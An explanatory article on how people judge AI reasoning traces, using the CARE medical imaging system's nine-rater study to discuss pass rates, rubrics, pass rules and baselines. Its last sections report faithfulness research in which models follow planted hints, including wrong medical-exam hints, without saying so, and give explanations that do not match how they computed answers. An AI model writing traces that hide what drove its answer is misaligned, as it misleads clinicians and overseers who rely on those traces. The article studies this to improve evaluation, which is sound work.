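# Human evaluation of AI reasoning traces: what pass rates measure, how raters are recruited, and what small panels can show

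## Reasoning traces, and a study in which nine people judged them

Many AI systems write out intermediate steps before they answer a question. Those steps, together with the output of any tools the system used, are called a reasoning trace. Researchers score the final answer separately. In medicine, where a doctor may want to know why a system reads a scan the way it does, some developers ask people with medical training to read the traces and judge whether the steps are sound. In their papers, the developers report the percentage of traces these readers accepted alongside the percentage for another system, and sometimes present it as evidence that the new system is accountable.

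Suppose two AI systems are asked which side of the chest contains fluid in an X-ray, and the correct answer is the left. The first writes that the lower outer corner of the left lung, normally a sharp angle between the diaphragm and the ribs, looks blunt, and that fluid collecting there would blunt it, so the fluid is on the left. The second writes that the heart is enlarged and that an enlarged heart pushes fluid to the left, but the heart in this image is of normal size. Both final answers are correct, so both systems get full marks on a test that scores only answers. Only the first reasoning trace is sound, meaning that its steps are factually right, are grounded (the image supports them) and support the final answer.

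Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, use "externalized reasoning" to mean intermediate steps in text, symbols or tool traces that an observer can inspect and check. They argue that accuracy is a poor guide to such reasoning because a model can reach a correct answer in at least three ways. First, it can reproduce something from its training data almost word for word. For example, a multiple-choice question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof requires only the stored label "appeal to ignorance". Second, it can rely on association. Asked where Sammy should go to be where the people are, a model can pick "populated areas" because the phrase is closely associated with words in the question. Third, it can search through intermediate steps, with each step, and the decision to stop, depending on what came before. Accuracy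 does not distinguish among the three, and their mix changes when the test questions, or many like them, were in the training data.

A model can also answer a question about a medical image correctly without using the image. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* illustrates this with a system that reports a normal liver on a CT scan when the picture it received was a chest X-ray. The research behind the article found that a common kind of training raised accuracy on questions about medical images but weakened the models' use of those images. Scale Labs tested 16 AI agents on auditing past patient records and found accuracies between 65.3% and 76.1%, which fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points once the scoring penalized prohibited shortcuts in the reasoning. Most tests would miss such problems because benchmarks for medical image understanding generally score only the final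 answer, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *M3CoTBench*. One remedy is to have people read the reasoning traces.

### Raters, cases and pass rates

A person who judges traces for a study is a rater, and all the raters in one study make up its panel. A case is one question with its image or patient description, and each system in the study produces one trace for it. One rater's verdict on one trace is a judgment. Suppose that three raters read the traces of a system A on four cases:

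| Case | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | pass | pass | pass |
| 3 | pass | fail | pass |
| 4 | fail | fail | fail |

Eight of the panel's 12 judgments are passes, so the pass rate is 67%. The researchers could also have counted traces instead of judgments. If a trace passes when most raters accept it, three of the four traces pass and the rate is 75%. If all three raters must accept it, the rate is 50%. Readers need to know which rule was used, because the same verdicts can produce all three rates.

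A pass rate alone also gives little idea of whether a system is good, because the raters may be lenient or the cases easy. Researchers therefore compare it with a baseline, the pass rate of another system or of a person. If the same raters give a pass in 6 of 12 judgments of traces from an older system B, the baseline is 50% and system A leads by about 17 percentage points.

### How CARE produces a trace

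Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, applied this procedure to a system that answers questions about medical images. The researchers, at Microsoft Research Asia and Yale, presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. They criticize most existing systems for going directly from image and question to answer, whereas a clinician first finds the abnormality, then examines it closely, and decides on that evidence. CARE accordingly divides the work among three specialized models, and a fourth model coordinates them.

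Given the question and the image, the first model proposes the names of relevant anatomical structures, findings or devices to look for, which the paper calls "medical entities". It is a small vision-language model (it takes in both images and text) with 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. No public training data existed for this task, so Du and colleagues took a large collection of medical images that already had labelled outlines and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write matching questions, about 10,000 of them for training.

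They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task several times and training makes the kinds of attempts that score well more likely. The score measures how close the proposed names are in meaning to the correct ones. A program pairs the two sets of names in the way that gives the highest total similarity, then averages the similarity over the pairs. "Pulmonary nodule" would therefore get credit when the correct name is "lung nodule", which it would not under exact matching. Smaller terms in the score discourage repetition and lists of more than five names. On a synthetic test set, the trained model reached 85.2% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for GPT-5, which was not trained for the task.

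The second model draws the outline. For each proposed name it produces a mask, a map that marks which pixels of the image belong to the structure, along with a confidence score

C = 1 − entropy / log 2,

where the entropy measures how undecided the model is about the pixels. If the model gives every pixel a 50% chance of belonging to the structure, C is 0; if it is certain about every pixel, C is 1. The system discards any mask that scores below 70%. That is stricter than it may sound: a model that was 95% sure of every single pixel would score about 71%. The threshold has only a modest effect on accuracy, and a question whose masks all fail the test still gets an answer, from the image alone.

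The third model answers the question. It has 8 billion parameters in the larger version of CARE, the one whose traces the raters read. Besides the full image it receives one of three kinds of visual evidence:

- a crop that enlarges the outlined region, for local detail
- the mask itself, for position and surroundings
- a uniform "global" mask, for questions that concern the whole picture, such as what kind of scan it is.

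The model receives the scan and the mask as separate images. Du and colleagues did not paint the mask over the scan because pixel values and contrast in a medical image can have a physical meaning. The model then writes out its reasoning, followed by a short answer.

How this third model learned to write its reasoning matters for anyone who later judges it. After a first round of training on worked examples, reinforcement learning rewarded each attempt by

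R = R_accuracy + R_format + R_length.

The first term rewards a correct final answer, and the second rewards putting the reasoning and the answer between the proper markers. The third is 0.25 × min(1, length of the reasoning / L), where L is a preset maximum, so longer reasoning gets a larger reward until it reaches L. None of the terms depends on whether the reasoning is true, so a correct answer with false reasoning gets the same reward as one with true reasoning of the same length. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 74.9% when Du and colleagues added the length term, which they think pushes the model to reason for longer and use the visual evidence.

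They acknowledge that a small model trained with this reward can give an answer that contradicts its own reasoning, because the reward checks only the answer. A second model could have checked the reasoning during training, but that would have taken a lot of computing, so they have the coordinator check it when the system is used.

The coordinator is a large general-purpose model, GPT-5 in the main version. It plans which specialized models to call, picks the kind of visual evidence, and reviews the result. It can skip the first two stages when a question concerns the whole image. In the review, it compares the third model's reasoning with that model's answer. It is instructed to verify the logic and leave clinical judgments alone, but when the reasoning and answer disagree, it may run the model again or correct them using its own reasoning.

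The review accounts for nearly all of the coordinator's benefit. Without a coordinator, CARE runs as a fixed sequence that tries all three kinds of evidence and takes a majority vote, and it averages 74.9% accuracy on the four test sets. Accuracy is 74.8% with a coordinator that only plans and 77.5% with one that plans and reviews. Averaged over the test sets, the coordinator's review corrected a wrong answer in 4.84% of cases and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 3.05%. Du and colleagues give an example in which the third model answered a question about a CT scan correctly and the coordinator replaced the answer with a hallucinated one.

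A full trace from this pipeline therefore combines output from several components. It can contain the coordinator's plan, the names proposed by the first model, the outlined region with its confidence score, the choice of crop, mask or whole image, the third model's written reasoning and answer, and the coordinator's review with the final answer. In one published example, the coordinator corrects a wrong proposal from the first model during the review. In another, a question about a body CT needed no local detail, so the trace has no proposed entities or outline. A rater who accepts or rejects a trace gives one verdict on all of this material.

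### The evaluation as published

The four test sets, OmniMedVQA, VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019, are public collections of questions about medical images and together cover more than ten image types. CARE was trained on material from the first three but not the fourth. GPT-4o judged answers to open-ended questions by comparing them with the reference answers. CARE with GPT-5 as coordinator averaged 77.54% accuracy, compared with 66.97% for GPT-5 alone and 72.29% for Lingshu-32B, the strongest medical model in the comparison.

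Those results are about final answers. Du and colleagues added a human evaluation to "quantify the accountability" of the method, and they report it in a few paragraphs and a small table in an appendix. They drew 35 cases at random from the four test sets, all with correct final answers, so the raters judged only the reasoning behind right answers. They built a website where a rater could examine the full reasoning process for a case and then give it a single mark of true or false, with no scale and no separate marks for each stage.

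Nine people took part. In the appendix, Du and colleagues describe them first as medical students and, in the next paragraph, as people who hold or are pursuing a PhD or MD in a field related to medicine and imaging. None of them knew about the project beforehand. The researchers explain that time was short and that these were the participants they could reach. They plan to work with experts who have clinical experience, which they call critical for real-world use.

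For the baseline, Du and colleagues kept CARE's three specialized models but replaced its coordinator, GPT-5, with GPT-4o, so the raters judged two versions of the same system. The table shows the pass rates alongside two averages that Du and colleagues measured for each version, accuracy on the four test sets and calls to the specialized models per question. They counted the calls only on OmniMedVQA.

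| Coordinator | Pass rate of traces | Accuracy of final answers | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.94% | 73.3% | 2.82 |
| GPT-5 | 82.14% | 77.5% | 2.50 |

The difference in pass rate is 8.2 percentage points. GPT-4o was also a weak coordinator in terms of accuracy, scoring 73.3%, which was lower than the majority vote with no coordinator. Du and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to change answers that the third model had got right.

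They conclude from the two pass rates that CARE is more accurate and, more importantly in their view, that its traces are more factually accurate and better grounded in the image, "thereby offering superior clinical accountability". This claim covers the design of the system and its traces, but not its use on patients. On the *CARE* project page (2026), the researchers restrict the system to research and rule out diagnosis and treatment.

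Newer models have since succeeded both coordinators, GPT-4o and GPT-5. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would withdraw them from ChatGPT on February 13. Developers kept access for longer, but under OpenAI's retirement schedule, standard access ends on December 11, 2026 for GPT-5 and on January 14, 2027 for GPT-4o. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 generation models as replacements, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the newer pair in that generation. The two pass rates therefore describe CARE with older coordinators, and a team that wanted fresh traces from the same versions would soon need a special arrangement with OpenAI.

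Du and colleagues do not report the following about the human evaluation:

- the number of judgments behind each percentage, and the number of passes
- whether every rater judged every case
- whether they counted passes by judgment or by trace
- a confidence interval, standard error or statistical test for either pass rate or for the difference
- how far the raters agreed with one another
- whether the raters judged both versions of CARE on the same 35 cases, and which version had to have answered a case correctly for it to enter the sample
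- whether the raters knew which coordinator had produced a trace
- the instructions to the raters in text form, including what "true" and "false" were to mean (the paper has a picture of the website).

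## What the rater is asked to decide

In CARE's human evaluation, Du and colleagues asked raters to mark each trace true or false. That single mark has to cover several properties, and a trace can have some but not others.

The examples in the table use the earlier chest X-ray with fluid on the left. The question is whether the fluid is on the left, on the right or on both sides, and the correct answer is "left". The angle between the diaphragm and the ribs looks blunt on the left and sharp on the right, and the heart is a normal size. For each property, the table gives a short trace that has it and one that lacks it.

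| Property | Trace that has it | Trace that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness: general medical statements are true | In an upright patient, fluid sinks to the bottom of the chest. | In an upright patient, fluid rises to the top of the chest. |
| Grounding: the image, record or cited source supports what the trace states about this patient | The left angle is blunt. | The heart is enlarged. |
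| Logical validity: each step follows from the evidence and the steps before it | The left angle is blunt, which suggests fluid on that side. | The left angle is blunt, so the patient has heart failure. (Fluid has many other causes.) |
| Completeness: the trace contains every step the conclusion needs | The left angle is blunt and the right one is sharp. Answer: left. | The left angle is blunt. Answer: left. (The right side could contain fluid too.) |
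| Support for the final answer: the steps give a reason for the answer | The left angle is blunt and the right one is sharp. Answer: left. | The heart is of normal size. Answer: left. |

A trace whose only flaw is that it is incomplete contains no false statements, so a rater looking for them will pass it. The last trace in the table is also easy to pass, because its one step is true and its answer is right.

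Real errors can be harder to classify. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system for checking medical AI responses, includes a response that gives a patient's creatine kinase as 204.50 units per litre. The laboratory report lists that number for a different enzyme and gives the creatine kinase as 39.00. Another response recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, and cites US guidance that excludes patients with LDL cholesterol above 190 mg/dL. The patient's level was 195. The statin may still be the right treatment, so a rater who can only choose between true and false has to decide how to mark a reasonable recommendation supported with guidance that doesn't apply to the patient.

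Researchers also define these properties differently. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, surveyed the criteria in use and found the terms highly unstandardized. "Faithfulness", for instance, can mean that the trace agrees with the source material, or that it reflects what led the model to its answer, which none of the five properties above covers. Their own list includes coherence, which requires that a step not rely on anything the trace has not introduced, such as "the second nodule" when no first nodule has been mentioned.

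Validity needs a looser definition in medicine than in mathematics, because clinical evidence rarely proves a diagnosis. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, therefore require each inference to be clinically defensible on the evidence available at that point. They are stricter about grounding, and count a finding as unsupported if it is not in the patient's record, even if it is plausible.

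When researchers score the properties separately, the results differ a good deal. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), most leading models get about 90% of their medical reasoning steps factually right, but their completeness scores are generally between 70% and 80%. In *MedGuideX* (2026), two practising physicians each compared anonymous pairs of responses to 20 cases. They preferred the new model's response for completeness 92% of the time and for clarity only 52% of the time. A reader could not tell from the overall figure of 77%, which excludes ties, that the two models were about equally clear.

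### One verdict per trace or one per step

When raters give one verdict per trace, each has to decide how much a single bad step matters. One rater may fail any trace that contains an error, while another may pass a trace that is mostly right. *Averaging Bias* (2026) describes a related problem, that people's judgments of whether summaries match their source documents are "not locally faithful". If raters of medical traces let several good steps outweigh a bad one, many traces could contain an error despite a high pass rate.

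A study can instead ask raters to judge each step of the reasoning. Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, using 40 real paediatric urology cases. A small language model recommended the next clinical step for each patient and wrote out its reasoning, which the researchers split at punctuation marks into 305 segments. Two physicians, one with more than 25 years of experience and one junior, labelled each segment correct, incorrect or uncertain. To be labelled correct, a segment had to be clinically appropriate, supported by the case and safe to trust in context. The physicians also commented briefly on every segment they did not label correct.

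In one of these cases, the patient had recovered from testicular pain and had mildly enlarged veins around the testicle. The physicians accepted the model's summary of the pain and its statement that such veins can cause a dull ache. They objected to the step between those two, which described the cause as "benign vascular or mechanical", because the phrase was unclear. They rejected the final step, which said that no further imaging was needed, because the patient needed a yearly ultrasound to track the size of the testicle. A single verdict of true or false would not have recorded these separate judgments. A verdict of true would have been worse than one of false, because a doctor might follow the mistaken recommendation.

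Judging a trace step by step requires a rule for errors that carry forward. Suppose a six-step trace makes a mistake in step 2, and steps 3 to 6 reason correctly from that mistake without restating it. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) uses a protocol in which each step is judged independently and a false claim counts again only if a later step repeats it, so five of the six steps would pass (83%). Kohli and colleagues instead told AI judges of mathematical solutions to mark any step based on an error as incorrect, so only step 1 would pass (17%).

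The step pass rate also depends on how researchers divide the trace. A segment in the urology study averages about 40 words and can contain several claims. If one claim is wrong, shorter segments would isolate it and let the others pass, raising the step pass rate without any change in the text. Raters also can't fail a missing step, because it has no segment. Kohli and colleagues partly addressed this by telling the physicians to mark down a segment that left out an important qualification. Measuring completeness requires a separate question about the whole trace.

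### Graded rubrics

A rubric replaces true and false with a scale for each property and describes what each score means. Jiang and colleagues propose seven areas, including factual accuracy and groundedness, the reasoning process, and clinical safety, each scored from 1 to 5. For completeness, a trace scores 2 if it omits one critical component and its conclusion is materially weaker or different as a result. It scores 3 if it covers everything critical but leaves out some supporting steps. Raters can then distinguish a trace that omits a dangerous alternative diagnosis from one that is merely brief.

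The descriptions depend on someone first deciding which components are critical in each case. Jiang and colleagues use case-specific criteria, reviewed by clinicians, for this. Preparing those criteria before the raters start is a large part of the work a rubric requires. The rubric is also new, and Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested how consistently raters apply it.

Researchers must choose a cut-off to turn graded scores into a pass rate. If ten traces score 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5 for completeness, 90% pass with a cut-off of 3 and 60% with a cut-off of 4. Averaging scores across properties can also hide a serious failure. A trace with four scores of 5 and a 1 for safety averages 4.2, even if it recommends a drug that could harm the patient. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a separate flag for critical safety errors, which high scores elsewhere cannot cancel.

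Some checks do not need a rater's opinion. Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks wherever possible, such as recalculating a number or replaying a tool call, and treat judgments made with a rubric as weaker evidence. In a medical trace, a program can recompute a liver disease score from the patient's laboratory values, and the rater then decides whether the score was relevant.

### Comparison with clinicians' reasons

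Researchers can compare a trace with reasoning that clinicians have already written, instead of asking someone whether the trace is sound. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains 14,489 cases from published case reports, in which doctors describe a patient and explain how they reached the diagnosis. AI models turned each report into a question, a correct diagnosis and a list of the clinicians' reasons. Four board-certified physicians reviewed 100 of the cases and judged the listed reasons faithful to the report and clinically relevant in 93% of them.

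The score, called reasoning recall, is the share of the clinicians' reasons that also appear in the model's trace. For one case it is

recall = |R ∩ T| / |R|,

where R is the set of reasons in the case report, T is the set of reasons in the trace, and the vertical bars mean "the number of". The recall of a model is the average over all cases. OpenAI's model o4-mini decided whether each reason appeared in the trace. A physician checked 89 of its decisions and agreed with 84.

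In one case, a patient developed psychosis after a liver transplant for Wilson disease, an inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the body. The clinicians diagnosed schizophrenia after ruling out three other explanations: a return of the Wilson disease, a side effect of the transplant drug tacrolimus, and drug use or another medical condition. A small model mentioned only the first, scored 1/3 and gave the wrong diagnosis. After training on other cases from the collection, the same model mentioned all three, scored 3/3 and answered correctly.

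The trace that scored 3/3 also contains a bad step. It dismisses the possibility that the patient rejected the transplant after failing to take the prescribed drugs, because the tacrolimus level was low. But a low level would be expected in a patient who had not been taking the drug. The bad step doesn't lower the score, because recall measures only how many of the clinicians' reasons appear in the trace.

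Wu and colleagues chose recall because case reports do not necessarily list every good reason, so a reason that appears only in the trace may be sound. Such a reason would still lower precision, which divides by the number of reasons in the trace. However, false reasons do not lower recall either. A trace with all three of the clinicians' reasons and five false ones has a recall of 100% and a precision of 37.5%.

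A model can raise its recall by writing more. Among the models Wu and colleagues tested, those with longer traces tended to have higher recall (a correlation of 0.79). DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 64.2%. This may be because better models write more, but the correlation is a reason for caution with a system like CARE, whose training rewarded longer reasoning. Recall is most useful as a measure of completeness, alongside a separate check for false statements.

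### Pass rules

A pass rule states how a judge should combine several findings into one verdict. Lan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *BrainTRACE*, have an unusually explicit one. Their benchmark contains 7,273 questions about series of brain MRI scans, in which a model has to follow a patient's condition from one scan to the next. For open-ended answers the rule is

P = F × S × E × U.

Each letter is either 1 or 0:

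- F is 1 if the answer contains every required fact, in any clinically equivalent wording.
- S is 1 if the answer meets every item that the question's rubric marks as critical.
- E is 1 if the answer has no critical error, such as the wrong side of the brain or growth reported as shrinkage.
- U is 1 if the answer makes no unsupported claim that would change the clinical interpretation.

Because the four values are multiplied, a single 0 fails the answer. In one published example, the reference answer places an abnormality in the left temporal region, and GPT-5.4's answer fails because it gives a fluent description of a mass in the right temporal region. Unlike recall, this rule also penalizes false additions, through E and U.

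An AI model, GPT-4o, judges each answer using the question and the rubric, but not the original radiology report. Two neuroradiologists checked its work on 60 answers. GPT-4o reported no critical error where they had found none, but it caught only about half of the critical errors that each of them found. Judging a sample of 52 answers from GPT-5.4 under the same rule, GPT-4o passed 32.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each passed 15.4%. A strict written rule can therefore still pass too many answers if the judge misses errors.

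Seventy of the BrainTRACE cases consist of six questions each, beginning with where the abnormality is and ending with an overall interpretation. Lan and colleagues call these questions steps, although the model answers them separately and they are not lines of a single trace. A case succeeds only if all six answers pass. This is a demanding standard even for a good system. If each step passes 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all six pass is

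0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

If steps pass or fail independently, a system that passes 90% of them would complete only 53% of six-step cases and 28% of twelve-step cases. To complete 90% of six-step cases, it would have to pass about 98% of steps.

Steps in a real case are unlikely to be independent, since a model that misreads the first scan will probably get later questions wrong too. When failures cluster in the same cases, more cases have no failures. With six steps that each pass 90% of the time, the share of cases with no failure can range from 40%, if no two failures occur in the same case, to 90%, if all six steps always fail together.

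Lan and colleagues tested models older than today's leading ones, and all of them were far below this level. GPT-5-mini had the highest step pass rate, 24.5%, but completed none of the 70 cases. GPT-5 passed 21.7% of steps and completed one case. If GPT-5's chance of passing each step had been independent of the others, it would have had about a one in ten thousand chance of completing any given case, so its one success fits the idea that good answers cluster within cases.

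The same arithmetic applies to CARE's figures. A full CARE trace can have six parts, from the coordinator's plan to its final review. If raters failed a trace whenever any part was wrong, and the parts were independent and equally reliable, the pass rates of 82.14% and 73.94% would correspond to about 96.8% and 95.1% for each part. The gap of 8.2 percentage points between whole traces would then come from a gap of less than two points between parts. If the raters instead forgave small errors, these figures for the parts would be too high. Without a stated rule, readers cannot tell which is closer to what the raters did.

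### Wording and what the rater sees

The questions "Is this reasoning correct?" and "Do you find an error?" produce different results when a rater is unsure about a step. The step fails under the first question because the rater cannot honestly call it correct, but passes under the second because the rater cannot point to an error.

No published experiment appears to have compared these two wordings on the same medical traces, but the labels in the urology study suggest how large the effect could be. Kohli and colleagues report 160 correct segments, 74 incorrect and 71 uncertain. The pass rate is 52% if only the correct segments pass and 76% if the uncertain ones pass too. That difference of about 23 percentage points is nearly three times the gap between the two versions of CARE, though raters might not treat every uncertain segment the same way when the question changes.

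Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by saying how to score doubtful cases. Kohli and colleagues count uncertain segments as failures, since a doctor should not rely on them without review. Under a similar rule in the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report*, a response is unsafe if missing or conflicting information leaves a serious safety concern unresolved.

The work each answer requires may also affect which one raters choose. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking labels suggested by an AI system showed a weak tendency to report too few errors, which saved them work. Raters who must write a comment only when they fail a step have a similar incentive to pass it. The comments in the urology study are valuable, but asking for them might lead tired or unpaid raters to report fewer failures.

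Researchers must also decide whether to show the correct answer. In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, the GPT model that labels the steps receives the correct answer along with the trace, and two graduate students then verify the labels. Knowing the answer can help a judge notice a false statement, but it could also make a rater more forgiving of weak steps that lead to the correct answer. A rater who knows the final diagnosis may also fail a trace for considering an alternative that was reasonable at the time. Jiang and colleagues tell raters to judge a diagnosis by the information available when the model made it.

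These effects are plausible, and an experiment could measure them by showing the answer to a random half of the raters. They are particularly relevant to CARE, because every case in its human evaluation had a correct final answer. Du and colleagues do not say whether the raters knew this. Knowing it should not have reassured them much, because on a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics cited by Lee and Hockenmaier, the rate of invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8%.

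The evidence about confident wording is better. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared the errors that crowdworkers and experts found in text that language models had been told to write more or less assertively. The more assertive the text was, the more the two groups differed on factual errors. Assertiveness had no significant effect on how often crowdworkers reported contradictions, irrelevant material or formatting errors. The experiment did not involve medical traces or raters with medical training, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But it suggests that two systems with equally good reasoning could get different pass rates because one sounds more certain. Kohli and colleagues warned their physicians against rewarding a segment just because it sounded fluent or plausible.

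### What a single verdict saves and loses

Raters can learn to give a single true-or-false verdict in minutes, and nobody has to prepare a list of required facts for each case. Raters can also fail a trace for a reason the researchers had not anticipated. More detailed marking takes time that clinicians may not have. The neuroradiologists who checked Lan and colleagues' judge each needed about an hour for 60 answers. At that pace, a rater who marked six parts of each trace for 35 cases and two versions of a system would need seven hours. A single verdict saves only some of that time, because the rater still has to read the whole trace, but it makes a study with volunteers much more feasible.

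The main drawback of a single mark is that nobody can tell afterwards why a trace failed. With GPT-5 as coordinator, about 18% of CARE's judgments or traces failed. The cause could have been a badly drawn outline, a false medical statement, a missing step or a faulty review by the coordinator, and each would need a different repair. The single mark also gives little support to Du and colleagues' conclusion about factual accuracy and grounding, because the raters never judged those two properties separately. The higher pass rate could equally reflect traces that were more complete or easier to follow.

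A short checklist recovers much of this information. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), two licensed physicians answered yes-or-no questions about factual errors, hallucinations, potential harm and completeness for 12 pairs of traces. They also rated the reasoning quality and chose the trace in each pair that gave them more confidence in the diagnosis. A study like CARE's could keep its true or false mark and add four or five such questions. Raters should answer them for every trace, including those that pass, so that failing a trace takes no more work than accepting it.

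## Whether the trace shows how the model reached its answer

A sound trace can still misstate how the model reached its answer. A trace is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to that answer. A faithful trace can also be unsound, and the chest X-ray with fluid on the left provides an example of each case.

Suppose the request to the model includes a colleague's note, "I think it's the left". The model answers "left", but would have answered "right" without the note. Its trace states that the left angle is blunt and the right one is sharp, so the fluid is on the left. The trace is sound because every step is true and supports the answer, but it is unfaithful because it leaves out the note. Suppose another model misreads the heart as enlarged and relies on a mistaken rule that an enlarged heart pushes fluid to the left. A trace that gives this reasoning is faithful but unsound.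 A clinician should reject it, but a developer could use it to find the faulty rule.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an explanation faithful if it identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how those factors led to the answer. ("Chain-of-thought" is a common name for a model's step-by-step text.) The answer must depend on the steps in the trace, and the trace must not leave out anything critical, though it doesn't have to record every internal calculation. Barez and colleagues also list soundness as a criterion, while accepting that a model can itself reason incorrectly.

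### Why reading the trace is not enough

A rater sees the text but not the computation behind it. Two models could write the same words about the left angle even if one used the angle to reach its answer and the other used the colleague's note.

Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly used something like a lookup table of approximate sums, such as "near 36 plus near 60". When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That is a correct way to add, so a mathematics teacher reading the explanation would have passed it.

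Sometimes a reader can tell that a trace is unfaithful. If a trace calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then uses the correct value, 13, without comment, the final answer did not come from the written calculation. But a trace without such slips may be unfaithful too.

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier steps in a trace influenced a later one. It used traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for 15 school mathematics problems. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the new version differed in meaning, they concluded that the deleted sentence had influenced the later one. Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree then answered 50 questions, each asking which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later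 one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right 40% of the time.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The trace begins with a restatement of the problem, continues with "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and later includes the statement that each sprint is 60 metres. The "Hmm" sentence was the one that influenced this statement, because without it the model wrote something else at that point. A reader would naturally attribute the statement to the sentence that first gives the distance.

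The example also shows a weakness of the test, since a deletion can change what the model writes next without changing how it solves the problem. Physicians might do better with medical traces than these readers did with arithmetic, though neither a scientific background nor familiarity with reasoning traces made a significant difference to the scores.

### Planting a hint

To find out what influenced an answer, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes too. In the most common test, they ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C. If the hint makes the model switch to C, they check whether the trace mentions the hint. Suppose hints change the model's answers to 40 out of 100 questions, and 10 of those 40 traces mention the hint. The acknowledgment rate is 10/40, or 25%. The other 60 questions are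 excluded because the hint had no visible effect on the answers.

Researchers at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes the results as acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 498 questions with the same kinds of hint. Their acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on model family and training than on size.

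These rates also depend on the test. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured a rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 on a similar test and 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. It is also difficult to decide whether a trace mentions a hint. Young reports that three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

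Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful traces on ordinary questions too. One sign is a pair of contradictory answers, such as "yes" to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?" If the model gives a plausible argument each time, something other than those arguments probably determines its answers.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) planted hints in 100 medical exam questions for ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the hint named a wrong option, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did. A clinician reading an explanation that left out the hint would see an argument for a wrong answer and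 no sign that the answer came from a hint.

Afolabi and colleagues also gave the same models a subtler cue, a set of examples in which the correct answer was always option B. On later questions where B was wrong, the models chose it only 1% to 2% of the time. Barez and colleagues cite research in which a similar pattern lowered the accuracy of two much older models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, by as much as 36%.

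### Does a missing hint make a trace unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a trace can leave out a hint and still be partly faithful. A short text cannot list everything that influenced a large computation, so it may be incomplete without being false. In their tests of three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful. But when they replaced those traces with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. In those cases the trace had contributed to the answer even though it left out the hint.

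Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many traces for each question, and calculated the chance that at least one out of *k* would mention the hint. For one model and a professor's hint, the chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 traces. It barely rose when the hint was in the question's metadata or marked with black squares. They take the rise as evidence that many of the omissions were due to incompleteness.

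This is less reassuring for a rater, who normally reads one trace. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one out of 16 did so would be

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89,

but 87% of individual traces would still leave it out. Zaman and Srivastava's objection does show that a hint test alone cannot establish that the rest of a trace is false. It doesn't show that a clinician can rely on a trace that leaves out the deciding factor.

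### Altering the trace

Researchers can also edit the trace itself and see whether the answer changes. *LIFT* (2025) scores the influence of a step by

log p(answer | question, trace) − log p(answer | question, altered trace),

where *p* is the probability the model gives to its original answer. Suppose the model gives "left" a probability of 0.90, and this falls to 0.30 when the researchers change "the left angle is blunt" to "the left angle is sharp". The step scores log(0.90/0.30), or about 1.1. If the probability falls only to 0.88, the score is about 0.02 and the step hardly mattered. A high score doesn't rule out other influences, so a trace whose steps all score well could still omit a colleague's note.

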